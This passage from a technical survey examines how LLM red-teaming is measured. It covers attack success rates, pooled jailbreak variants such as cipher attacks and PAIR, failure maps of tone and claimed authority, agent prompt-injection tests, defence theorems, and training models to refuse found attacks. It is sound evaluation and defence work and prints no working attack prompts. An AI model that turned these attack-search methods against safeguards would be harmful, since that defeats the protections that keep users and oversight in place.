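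Even with better judges, some success rates would not be comparable, because some methods get more tries per request than others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and GCG 31% on the same model. The winning method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. In their own test, they sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B at a high temperature for each of 160 unaltered requests. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best of 17 attack methods had a published rate of 88% on the same requests, though with a different judge, and most of the others were below 60%. Some of the requests were also harmless. Of ten that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did.

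### Pooling the variants of an attack

Published rates can also be too low, because a paper often reports only one version of an attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one tested variant succeeds. The variant sensitivity measure, or VSM, shows how far the best variant is from the average one:

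VSM = (best success rate − average success rate) / best success rate

A VSM of 0 means all variants work equally well, and a value near 1 means the best variant is an exception. Maple and colleagues measured both on 100 HarmBench requests. They tested PAIR with three attacker instructions and one to three rounds of refinement. They also tested 36 combinations of settings for a cipher attack, which teaches the model a letter substitution before making the request.

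| Attack and target model | Best variant | Average variant | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Cipher, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Pooling the variants raised success by 18 to 33 percentage points over the best single variant. A developer who fixed only the requests that the best variant exposed would therefore miss many others. But the pool had up to 36 attempts at each request while the best variant had one, so repeating the best variant might have closed part of the gap.

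Some of the pooled successes may also be false alarms. The judge flagged nothing in 15 of the cipher settings on Mistral, so it did not raise false alarms in every setting. But those 15 settings scrambled most of the alphabet, so Mistral may have produced little that any judge would flag.

VSM depends heavily on which variants a tester includes. The best cipher setting on Mistral left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was effectively in plain text. The six such settings averaged 66% and together covered 95% of the requests. If Maple and colleagues had tested only those six, the VSM would have been 0.19 instead of 0.80. The published value is high mostly because the cipher weakened the attack in many of the other settings.

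### Measuring the spread of failures

Union coverage counts requests, so it could reach 100% even if every request failed in the same way. To measure variety, testers can sort the successes into kinds and calculate how evenly they are spread. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, use two indices for this. If a share pₖ of the successes belongs to kind k, and there are K possible kinds, then:

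normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ²

Normalised entropy runs from 0, when all the successes are of one kind, to 1, when they are spread evenly across all the possible kinds. The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two successes picked at random are of different kinds, and its maximum is 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of possible kinds. The table shows both measures for 100 invented successes of four possible kinds.

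| Successes of each kind | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson index |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The indices rank the middle two rows differently. Entropy is more sensitive to rare kinds, so it is higher for the search that found all four kinds. The Gini–Simpson index gives more weight to the most common kinds, so it is slightly higher for the search in which no single kind made up 70% of the successes.

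ASPIRE tests agents for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that the agent reads. He et al. sorted the vulnerabilities by injection method and by consequence, such as an unauthorised payment. With Gemini-3.7-Flash as the attacker, entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.78 for methods and 0.90 for consequences. With the smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, it was 0.77 and 0.59. The smaller model's methods were almost as varied, but they caused a narrower range of harms. Measuring only the variety of attacks would have missed this difference.

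ASPIRE also depends less on a judge than most of the methods above, because it confirms a success only if a rule-based check finds that the harmful action took place, for example that the agent called the relevant tool. A tester can accept many different consequences and still check each one reliably, but rule-based checks work better for actions than for harmful text.

### Estimating the kinds nobody has seen

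Both indices describe the failures a search has found. Ecologists have long estimated what their surveys miss, since a sample of rainforest insects never includes every species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an insect, and each behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species.

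The methods use the rarest kinds in the sample to estimate how many are missing. Suppose a red team has 200 successes, which fall into 30 kinds. It has seen 12 kinds exactly once and 6 kinds exactly twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and n is the number of successes. To see why, set aside each success in turn and check whether its kind appears among the other 199. For 12 of the 200 it doesn't, so each of those would have been new if it had come last.

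An estimate called Chao1 gives the number of kinds still unseen:

f₀ ≈ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂) = (199 / 200) × 144 / 12 ≈ 12

Here f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice. Suppose every rare kind turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, f₀, f₁ and f₂ are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂). The factor (n − 1)/n is a small correction. If some kinds are much rarer than others, more than 12 may remain unseen, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

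The red team can also use a formula from *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) to estimate that another 200 successes would reveal seven or eight new kinds of failure and reduce the chance that the next success reveals another to about 2%. That chance is now 6% per success, but if only 5% of attempts succeed, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 0.3%.

False alarms especially distort these estimates because the judge can misread one odd answer as a rare kind of failure. If 4 of the 12 kinds seen only once were false alarms, the estimates would fall to 4% and about 5 unseen kinds.

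The 6% is an estimate, and the true chance could be higher. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) describes f₁/n as a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, f₁/n was at least as large as the true chance in just 53% of runs.

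*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level even if a developer checks it after every test and stops as soon as it is low enough. The method treats testing as a series of bets that new kinds of failure have become rare. Winnings grow when a test reveals no new kind and shrink when it does, and the developer can stop once they are too large to attribute to luck. On records of real coding agents, it took about 3,045 sessions on average to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. An extension that combined a cheap judge with occasional reliable labels needed only 896 reliable labels, but it had to examine 8,943 sessions.

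### Why a search is not a survey

All these estimates assume that the tester draws each test independently from the same source. A red-teaming search breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose the next prompt. An evolutionary search that finds a rare kind of failure may copy it dozens of times, so that kind no longer counts as rare and the estimate of unseen failures is too low. A search that rewards novelty or discards near-duplicates makes the estimate too high. If it keeps only one success of each kind, f₁ equals n, and the estimated chance of a new kind is 100% however thorough the search has been.

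AFL, the fuzzer Böhme tested, also adapts as it runs. In one test on an image library, his published counts give an estimate of about 6,370 reachable program paths at 12 hours and about 5,200 at one day. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was certainly too low. Across six programs, Böhme found that the estimates improved as the fuzzer ran longer, but most red-teaming searches make far fewer attempts than the 125 million inputs AFL had tried after one day.

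Li and colleagues' method can allow for adaptive choices if the tester knows the ratio of each task's probability in real use to its probability in the test. The method weights each new failure by that ratio, which must have an upper limit. A tester could meet these conditions when choosing among known categories of user request, but not when using an optimised suffix, because nobody knows how often real users would send it. A simpler option is to stop the search, freeze the attacker and draw a fresh batch of independent prompts from it. The estimates would then be valid only for that attacker.

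Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same distinction for ordinary software. f₁/n estimates what the fuzzer would find next when a fuzzer supplies the inputs, and what users would encounter when users supply them.

The answer also depends on how the tester defines a kind. If the red team sorted its 200 successes into five broad topics and saw each topic many times, f₁ would be zero and nothing would seem to be missing. Treating every wording as its own kind would raise f₁ to 200, and everything would seem to be missing. Li and colleagues grouped descriptions of the agents' failures into 538 categories, and a coarser grouping would have let testing stop sooner. They also suggest a more practical definition, under which a failure is new if none of the developer's existing fixes would prevent it. Whatever the definition, the guarantee covers only failures that the checker can recognise,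 as Böhme points out.

### What finding nothing can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how high the true harm rate could be when a test finds no failures. If 520 independent prompts draw no harmful answers, the true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. The next table gives the chance that a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful answers in a test.

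| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1% and almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%. Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure as evidence. If the question is whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the question is whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3, and a single harmful answer would shift the odds more, toward the higher rate.

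Real tests provide weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because many of the prompts are variations on a few templates and their results tend to agree. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two common benchmarks were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real users' queries. That sample came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send.

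An adaptive search needs a different calculation. Since each prompt depends on earlier results, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it makes hundreds of attempts. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. If it succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that.

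Kaur argues that a high success rate is the wrong goal, citing Chouldechova and colleagues, who questioned whether success rates are comparable. The argument is especially relevant to wide targets, because accepting more answers can raise the success rate against every model, including those whose answers are harmless enough to release, which makes the test worse at telling models apart. To measure how well a search separates unsafe models from acceptable ones, a developer would have to run it on a known example of each. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models with a known dangerous capability but almost never report how often their tests succeed on those models.

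## Do the maps describe the model or the search?

Besides a success rate, a quality-diversity archive gives a tester a grid, or map, that a developer could use to decide which of the target model's weaknesses to fix first. The pattern on the grid depends on those weaknesses, but also on which prompts the search tried, where a scorer placed them and how a judge rated the answers.

### A grid of indirectness and authority

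Munshi and colleagues published their failure maps in February 2026. One axis of their 25-by-25 grid runs from a direct request to a highly metaphorical one, and the other from claiming no authority to claiming that of an administrator or expert. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, which determines its cell. The search starts with 100 prompts and generates 15,000 more by changing archived ones. Half of the changes move a prompt along one of the two axes, and the rest include paraphrasing it and combining it with another prompt.

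Two judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate each answer for ten kinds of harm, such as fraud and hate speech. The prompt's score is the highest of the ten ratings:

Q(x) = max over c of r_c(x)

Here r_c(x) is the judges' rating for harm category c. A cell counts as failing if its best prompt scores above 0.5. A prompt can enter an empty cell only if it scores at least 0.05, so a cell may be empty because the search never reached it or because every answer there was harmless.

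They gave four other methods the same 15,000 queries and placed the resulting prompts on the same grid. TAP, the only new one, searches a tree of possible attacks and drops unpromising branches. The table shows how many of the 625 cells each method filled and how many failed.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled, failing | GPT-OSS-20B: filled, failing | GPT-5-Mini: filled, failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 394, 370 | 227, 146 | 452, 0 |
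| PAIR | 384, 291 | 395, 73 | 366, 0 |
| TAP | 261, 255 | 160, 68 | 188, 0 |
| GCG | 45, 173 | 217, 0 | not reported |
| Random prompts | 33, 30 | 5, 3 | 31, 0 |

MAP-Elites found the most failing cells on both models that failed, and twice as many as PAIR on GPT-OSS-20B. This is good evidence that it finds failures across a wider range of tones than the other methods. But it had an advantage, because half of its changes were designed to move prompts around this grid.

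The empty cells are harder to interpret. PAIR filled 395 cells on GPT-OSS-20B, so it must have reached at least 168 that MAP-Elites left empty. Those gaps come from the MAP-Elites search, although Munshi and colleagues take its low coverage on this model as a hint that large parts of the grid resist the search's changes.

The GCG figures for Llama cannot both be right, because 45 filled cells cannot include 173 failing ones. If 173 is correct, GCG filled at least 28% of the grid, not 7.2%. Either way, coverage on these axes is a poor test of GCG, because its suffixes leave a request's tone mostly unchanged.

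### Are the failures connected?

Munshi and colleagues have some evidence for connected regions of similar failures, which they call "behavioral attraction basins". On Llama, nearly every cell the search reached failed. PAIR, which doesn't use the grid, also found failures in 291 cells. In shorter searches of 3,000 queries on five other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, 28 cells failed on all five. If each model's failing cells were scattered independently, the expected number would be below one. The strongest form of the claim is that certain combinations of tone and authority are dangerous for language models in general, and that a developer who blocks individual prompts will leave most of the weakness in place.

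However, a map like the one for Llama could look connected without any such structure. If 370 of 625 cells failed at random, only about 3% of failing cells away from the edges would have no failing cell directly beside them. The search also fills many cells by slightly changing a prompt from elsewhere in the archive, so neighbouring cells may hold close variants of one successful prompt.

Each cell also shows only its best result. The Llama search tried about 38 prompts for every cell it filled. If each cell got 38 tries and every prompt drew a harmful answer 5% of the time, 86% of cells would contain at least one harmful answer and count as failing, even though no prompt would be in the failure region at a threshold of one half.

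The maps also don't show whether neighbouring prompts lead to similar answers. The score is the highest of ten ratings, whatever its category, so one cell may hold a request about fraud and the next a request about self-harm. The Llama map does support the weaker claim that the search could get a harmful answer at nearly every combination of tone and authority it reached.

GPT-OSS-20B is a better test because only 23% of the whole grid failed, and many of the failing cells would be isolated if they were scattered at random. Munshi and colleagues describe its failures as concentrated among direct requests with little or moderate authority and along the edge with the most authority. But they also describe failing and safe cells as intermixed, and some of the clustering could arise because the search copies prompts.

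### Scores that shape the landscape

GPT-5-Mini's highest score was exactly 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues call a hard ceiling and attribute to strong alignment. The scoring formula offers another explanation. Their settings give equal weight to the judges' vote and their average probability, which suggests

score = 0.5 × vote + 0.5 × probability

with a vote of 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. If both judges vote safe, the score cannot exceed 0.50, however the model behaves. GCG's highest score on GPT-OSS-20B was also 0.5, although other attacks on that model reached 1.00, so the ceiling doesn't seem specific to GPT-5-Mini.

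The finding that GPT-5-Mini had no failing cells is consistent with this explanation, and would mean that the judges kept voting safe. But the model's average score of 0.47 would then require an average probability of 0.94 alongside those votes, which makes little sense if the number is the probability of harm. It would make sense if the judges were reporting confidence in their own verdicts. In that case, the "moderate" plateau on the map would consist of answers that the judges were almost certain were safe.

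This matters when testers change the threshold. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) ran a short search on GPT-5-Mini with the threshold lowered to 0.30. Seven of the 14 filled cells counted as unsafe, but some of those could be ordinary refusals.

How prompts are placed on the grid may also create patterns. Munshi and colleagues found narrow bands at certain levels of authority where scores change abruptly, and infer that models have thresholds for recognising authority. But GPT-5-Mini chose the coordinates, and language models often favour round numbers. Each cell is 0.04 wide, so four of the 25 rows, starting at 0.16, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.76, contain no multiple of 0.05. On the Llama map, the bands of low scores lie at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, close to three of those rows.

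Two other results fit this explanation. If the scorer used only multiples of 0.05, prompts could reach at most 441 cells, which is close to the study's highest coverage of 452. Munshi and colleagues list the coordinates of twelve cells that failed on all five additional models. With coordinates counted from zero, all twelve cells contain a multiple of 0.05 on both axes. The shared failures may therefore partly reflect where the scorer tends to put prompts. The scorer's raw numbers would show whether the bands come from the models or from rounding.

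### The same search, run again

In the shorter searches, Munshi and colleagues ran each model three times. Coverage averaged 24.3% on Llama 4 Maverick, with a standard deviation of 15.0 percentage points, and 27.9% on Mistral Large 3, with a standard deviation of 12.8. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the standard deviation was below one point. Maverick had 128 failing cells, give or take 84, and Sonnet 4.6 had 85, so another set of runs could reverse their order. The highest score varied by about 0.01 or less on every model. A single run was therefore enough to show that a model could fail badly, but not to measure how widely it failed.

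Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found even larger swings between runs within individual harm categories. The study ran MAP-Elites three times on each of four generations of Google's Gemma models, using a 288-cell grid of attack strategy, encoding and harm category. For copyright requests to Gemma 4, the success rates in the three runs were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%, which match 1, 25 and 1 of the category's 36 cells. For cybercrime requests to Gemma 2, they were 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0%. A developer who saw only one of these runs could easily have chosen the wrong category to fix.

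Changing the definition of success also changed the maps. The first version of the study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, and reported that copyright attacks succeeded 100% of the time in all four generations. The November 2026 version requires a harmful answer, and the rates fell to between 16% and 34%. A larger judge confirmed 34 of 46 harmful verdicts. Overall agreement between the judges was weak (kappa 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though a sample of mostly high-scoring answers tends to lower kappa.

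The broad ranking was more stable than the details. Under both definitions, Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least. Gemma 3 also had the highest rate when Mitra sent 400 plain requests with no search.

Failures in the same region of two maps may have different causes. When Mitra replayed each archive on the other generations, only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks drew a harmful answer. Overlapping maps therefore establish that two models share a weakness only if the same prompts work on both.

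Coverage can also be identical on models that behave very differently. In Mitra's earlier study, every archive filled 36 of 216 cells, although one target model complied with every strategy and another never fully complied. There were also 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, so each pair may have always produced prompts in the same length range. In that case, no search could have filled more than 36 cells.

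### What survived the defences

Munshi and colleagues repeated their Llama search with three defences in front of the model: a filter for improbable wording, a paraphraser, and a rewriter that followed written principles. Of the 370 cells that had failed before, 76.5% still failed with the filter, 70.0% with the paraphraser and 27.3% with the rewriter.

With the rewriter, the number of filled cells fell from 394 to about 117, of which about 107 failed. About 101 of those 107 had also failed without a defence. The share of filled cells that failed barely changed, from 93.9% without a defence to 91.5% with the rewriter, so a developer who saw only that share would wrongly think the rewriter had achieved nothing.

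The 27.3% figure also doesn't mean that the rewriter made the other 269 cells safe. At most ten of the cells filled in the second search scored below the threshold, so at least 259 of the 269 were empty. The rewriter may have made the prompts from those cells harmless, or it may have moved them to other cells. To find out, a tester could send the original 370 prompts through the rewriter and judge the answers.

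### The continuity bound

Munshi and colleagues go further and conclude that no continuous defence can remove these regions. Their argument rests on a theorem that Bhatt and colleagues prove in full and have checked by computer. A defence D rewrites each prompt before the target model reads it. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't split into separate pieces;
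- the harm score f changes continuously with the prompt, and some prompts score below the threshold τ while others score above it;
- D is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- D leaves every prompt that scores below τ unchanged.

Under these assumptions, D must leave at least one prompt z exactly on the threshold. Some safe prompts are arbitrarily close to z, and D leaves them all unchanged. Because D is continuous, it cannot change z either.

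The bound extends this to nearby prompts. Suppose that moving a prompt by a distance d changes its harm score by at most L × d, and that D can stretch the distance between two prompts by a factor of at most K. Since D leaves z in place, it sends a prompt x to somewhere within K × distance(x, z) of z. The score there can be lower than τ by at most L times that distance:

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L × K × distance(x, z)

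The bound is correct, but it doesn't imply that failures survive. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's harm score is its own number, and the threshold is 0.5. A defence leaves every number below 0.5 alone and turns every other number x into 1 − x, so 0.9 becomes 0.1. This defence meets all the assumptions, with L and K both equal to 1, and the bound holds exactly. Yet every prompt above 0.5 becomes safe, and the prompt at 0.5 doesn't move. The bound also gets weaker further from z, so it constrains near misses more than the worst attacks.

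Bhatt and colleagues have a stronger theorem that does guarantee surviving failures. It applies to any prompt for which

f(x) > τ + ℓ × (K + 1) × distance(x, z)

where ℓ is the largest change in score, per unit of distance moved, that the defence achieves. The harm score must therefore rise faster than the defence can bring it down. If the defence moves some prompt in the steepest direction, ℓ equals L and no prompt can meet the condition.

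In their own experiment, the number of cells that stayed unsafe depended heavily on the defence. A map of GPT-3.5 Turbo had 82 filled cells, of which 66 were unsafe. They simulated a defence that moves each unsafe prompt towards a safe cell by a limited number of steps. With limits of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps, the number of unsafe cells fell to 55, 47, 29, 3 and 0. This defence isn't continuous, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem. Only one test used a defence that both moved prompts and met the stronger theorem's condition. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would stay unsafe, and they did. But the researchers had designed that defence to move prompts in directions that barely change the harm score.

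Bhatt and colleagues say the theorems exclude safety training, changes to a model's architecture, hard blocklists, output filters and human review. They also exclude systems that reject suspicious prompts instead of rewriting them. At least two of the defences Munshi and colleagues tested also seem to fall outside the assumptions, because a filter with a cut-off is not continuous and a paraphraser normally changes safe prompts too.

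Real prompts are strings of discrete tokens. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous surface can pass through any finite set of measured scores, but a real defence need not be continuous on that surface. They also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a defence that makes every prompt safe and leaves the safe ones unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with one harmless request does this, and a developer may accept the loss of information.

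Munshi and colleagues report no violations of the bound, but their data could hardly have violated it. They estimate L as 6.75 and K as between 13 and 23, so L × K is at least 88. With τ at 0.5, the bound drops below zero within 0.006 of z, about a seventh of a cell's width. Beyond that distance it can't be violated, because harm scores are never negative.

### What coverage can certify

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (August 2026), Shihab and Afrin work out what an archive can guarantee. A process reward model scores each step of reasoning so that developers can select or reward good solutions. Shihab and Afrin start with correct solutions to maths problems and look for edits that make the final answer wrong but raise the score. Their grid has five kinds of edit in five sizes.

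Shihab and Afrin count three things separately: the cells where the search tried a valid edit, the cells where an edit succeeded, and the cells with an established upper limit on how bad any remaining attack could be. A blank area on a failure map often doesn't show which of these is missing. Only an upper limit gives a guarantee, and finding no failures doesn't establish one.

Even with such limits in place, the share of cells covered does not determine how bad the worst remaining cell is. To prove this, suppose every cell is equally bad and a developer fixes all but one. Coverage is then nearly complete, but the worst remaining failure is as bad as before. To illustrate this, Shihab and Afrin built an artificial 24-by-24 grid with known severities of up to 1. They let MAP-Elites explore it and treated every cell it reached as repaired, assigning each a severity of 0.017.

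| Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Coverage does limit average severity. At 96% coverage, the average is at most 0.96 × 0.017 + 0.04 × 0.62, or about 0.04, provided that the repairs haven't made other cells worse. A developer could use that figure to judge typical harm, but not the risk of a single catastrophic answer.

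A limit on the worst case needs a measure of distance between attacks:

worst severity ≤ ε + L × r

Here ε is the worst severity among the tested attacks after repair, L is how fast severity can change with distance, and r is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. Nobody knows L or r for attacks written in ordinary language. Shihab and Afrin put rough estimates into the formula for their 25-cell grid and got 0.48 when they assumed 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells had been tested, and 0.02 when they assumed all 25 had. They call this a diagnostic, not a guarantee, because testing one edit in every cell still leaves most possible edits untested.

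Shihab and Afrin's results on real models show why a report should give coverage and severity separately. On Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the search found 44 successful edits in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest raised the score by 0.294. On a second model, from RLHFlow, it found successes in all 25 cells, but the largest rise was 0.005, so this model was much less exploitable despite its complete coverage. On a third model, the software failed to read the scores and returned only zeros. The resulting map would have looked perfectly safe, so they excluded it.

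As with the judges' votes on GPT-5-Mini, the Qwen results depended on how the scores were combined. The researchers averaged the scores of all the steps, and many successful edits added fluent but useless checking steps after a wrong answer. If four steps average 0.6 and an edit adds four that average 0.9, the overall average rises to 0.75. An edit that only adds steps cannot, however, raise the lowest score. When the researchers used the lowest score instead of the average, the number of successful edits fell from 44 to one, although the model was unchanged.

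MAP-Elites gave no advantage in coverage here. With 45 evaluations per problem, random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each found successes in 48% of cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites and 12% for a search that kept only the best edit. A grid of 25 cells is small enough to try every cell. The Qwen result also comes from only 107 problems, and many successes were small. Edits raised the score on 17% of problems, but by more than 0.05 on only 8%.

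### Changing only the objective

None of these studies establishes whether a set-valued objective makes a search cover more of the failure region than a fixed target does. A direct test would change only the objective, keep the search method, starting prompts, budget and judge the same, and measure how widely the successful prompts are spread. No published study appears to have done this. Zhu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues changed the objective within GCG, but they counted successful requests and did not measure spread. Munshi and colleagues measured spread, but their comparison of GCG with MAP-Elites changed both the search method and the objective.

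The nearest published comparison is another experiment by Munshi and colleagues. They kept MAP-Elites and the grid but replaced the ten-category harm score with a toxicity score, which tends to miss harmful content written in a neutral tone, such as misinformation. The number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 on Llama and from 146 to 103 on GPT-OSS-20B, while coverage hardly changed. This suggests that a search can find failures in more places when its score covers more kinds of harm. But both scores accept many answers, so the experiment compares a wide set of accepted answers with a narrower one and includes no fixed target.

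The average harm score fell to 78% of its original value on all three models, which would be a surprising coincidence for separate searches on models that behave so differently.

A direct test would also need other axes. A suffix of nonsense tokens hardly changes how indirect a request is, so two GCG searches could look identical on this grid even if they had found different weaknesses. Sorting the successes by the kind of answer would be more informative.

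### Checks on a failure map

The most basic check is to repeat the whole search with new random starts, but three runs per model are too few to compare two models. Mitra notes that even if every run on one model gives a higher rate than every run on the other, a permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six runs into two equal groups are that extreme. With five runs per model, the p-value would be 2/252, or 0.008. The tester could also publish how often each cell failed across the runs, to distinguish cells that failed in every run from those that failed only once.

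A second judge can rate the saved answers without any new queries to the target model. The tester can also try other descriptors with little extra work by placing the saved prompts on a new grid, for example by subject and length. If failing prompts that were neighbours on the first grid are scattered on the second, the choice of axes may have produced the connected region. Having another model score the prompts on the original axes would test for patterns caused by rounding.

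The best prompt in each cell also needs retesting, because it may have been kept for one lucky answer. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, explain that MAP-Elites tends to keep lucky solutions when scores vary by chance, so the scores collected during a search cannot be trusted. They retest every archived solution 512 times, where earlier studies used 50 repeats, and build a corrected archive from the results, moving solutions to other cells where necessary. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) describes a method that does some of this during the search. In one example, it uses 32 of every 128 evaluations to retest solutions already in the archive. For a language model, repeated answers would give an estimate of F(x), the probability that the prompt draws a harmful answer.

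Retesting a cell's best prompt still gives no information about the rest of the cell. To learn about the rest, a tester has to write fresh prompts for each cell without selecting them for harm, for example by having a model rewrite randomly chosen requests with a given tone and level of authority. If 59 such prompts draw no harmful answers, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of prompts written this way for that cell would draw one. Doing this for all 625 cells would take 36,875 queries, about two and a half times as many as the original search. Sampling several answers to each fresh prompt would also let the tester estimate what share of the cell lies in the failure region, which no search for the best prompt can measure.

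## Does training on a wider range of failures protect a model better?

A developer can test a failure map by training the model to refuse the attacks that a search found, then attacking it with other methods. If the found attacks are representative of the failure region, the training should also stop attacks that the other methods find. If they cover only part of the region, the training will block those attacks but the model will still fail elsewhere in the region.

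### How to test a repair

A full test has five steps:

1. Collect successful attacks on the target model with method A.
2. Train a copy of the model to refuse most of them, and save the rest for testing.
3. Send the saved prompts to the trained copy, then run method A again from scratch against it.
4. Attack the copy with methods B and C, which supplied no training data.
5. Measure how well the copy still performs ordinary tasks and how often it refuses harmless requests.

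The next table shows why the saved prompts alone prove little. It gives invented success rates for an untrained model and three trained copies.

| Model | A, saved prompts | A, new search | B | C | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 2% |
| Narrow fix | 2% | 75% | 65% | 60% | 2% |
| Broad fix | 2% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Over-refusal | 2% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 45% |

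A developer who sent only the saved prompts would see a fall from 80% to 2% in all three copies, even though one copy is almost as vulnerable as before and another is nearly useless. Kim and colleagues' "purple" models were a real example of the narrow fix. Their training protected them on familiar questions but not against a gradient search.

### Searching again after the repair

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues tested a repaired model with saved prompts and with a new search, and got very different results. They ran Rainbow Teaming 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama 2 model wrote refusals to the 1,200 prompts from 12 runs, and they trained the 7B model on these refusals. They kept the 300 prompts from the other three runs for testing.

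GPT-4 judged 92% of the 300 test prompts successful before training and 0.3%, about one prompt, after it. But when the researchers reran the whole search on the trained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded. The test prompts came from separate runs but with the same categories and mutating model, so they probably resembled the training prompts. The 39% is therefore a better guide to what an adaptive attacker would still find.

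A fall from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of search and training to help more. When Hu and colleagues later ran two such rounds with their own attacker, its success rate fell only modestly.

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested the trained model with PAIR, which had supplied none of the training data. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero. This is evidence that the training's protection extended beyond Rainbow Teaming's own prompts, though PAIR rarely succeeded even before the training. Rainbow Teaming and PAIR both write readable requests, so the result may not extend to GCG's nonsense suffixes.

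### Training on one attacker and testing with another

Researchers can compare training sets by training a separate copy of the model on each method's attacks and then attacking every copy with every method. Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 with Gemma-2b-it and six methods, using 1,024 prompts from each. They generated the refusals by instructing the model itself to refuse.

The copy trained on attacks from the refitted GFlowNet was the most resistant to the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the novelty-seeking attacker had never succeeded against this model, REINFORCE generated almost the same prompt every time, and the plain GFlowNet is the first stage of the refitted method. In the more informative reverse comparison, none of the other five copies could withstand the refitted GFlowNet's attacks.

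In 2025, Yun and colleagues used the same design on four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with three runs for each. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over the four models, with a row for each training set and a column for each attacker.

| Training set | REINFORCE | Novelty reward | GFlowNet | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
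| Imitations of published attacks | 65% | 48% | 74% | 77% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty reward | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| Active Attacks | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

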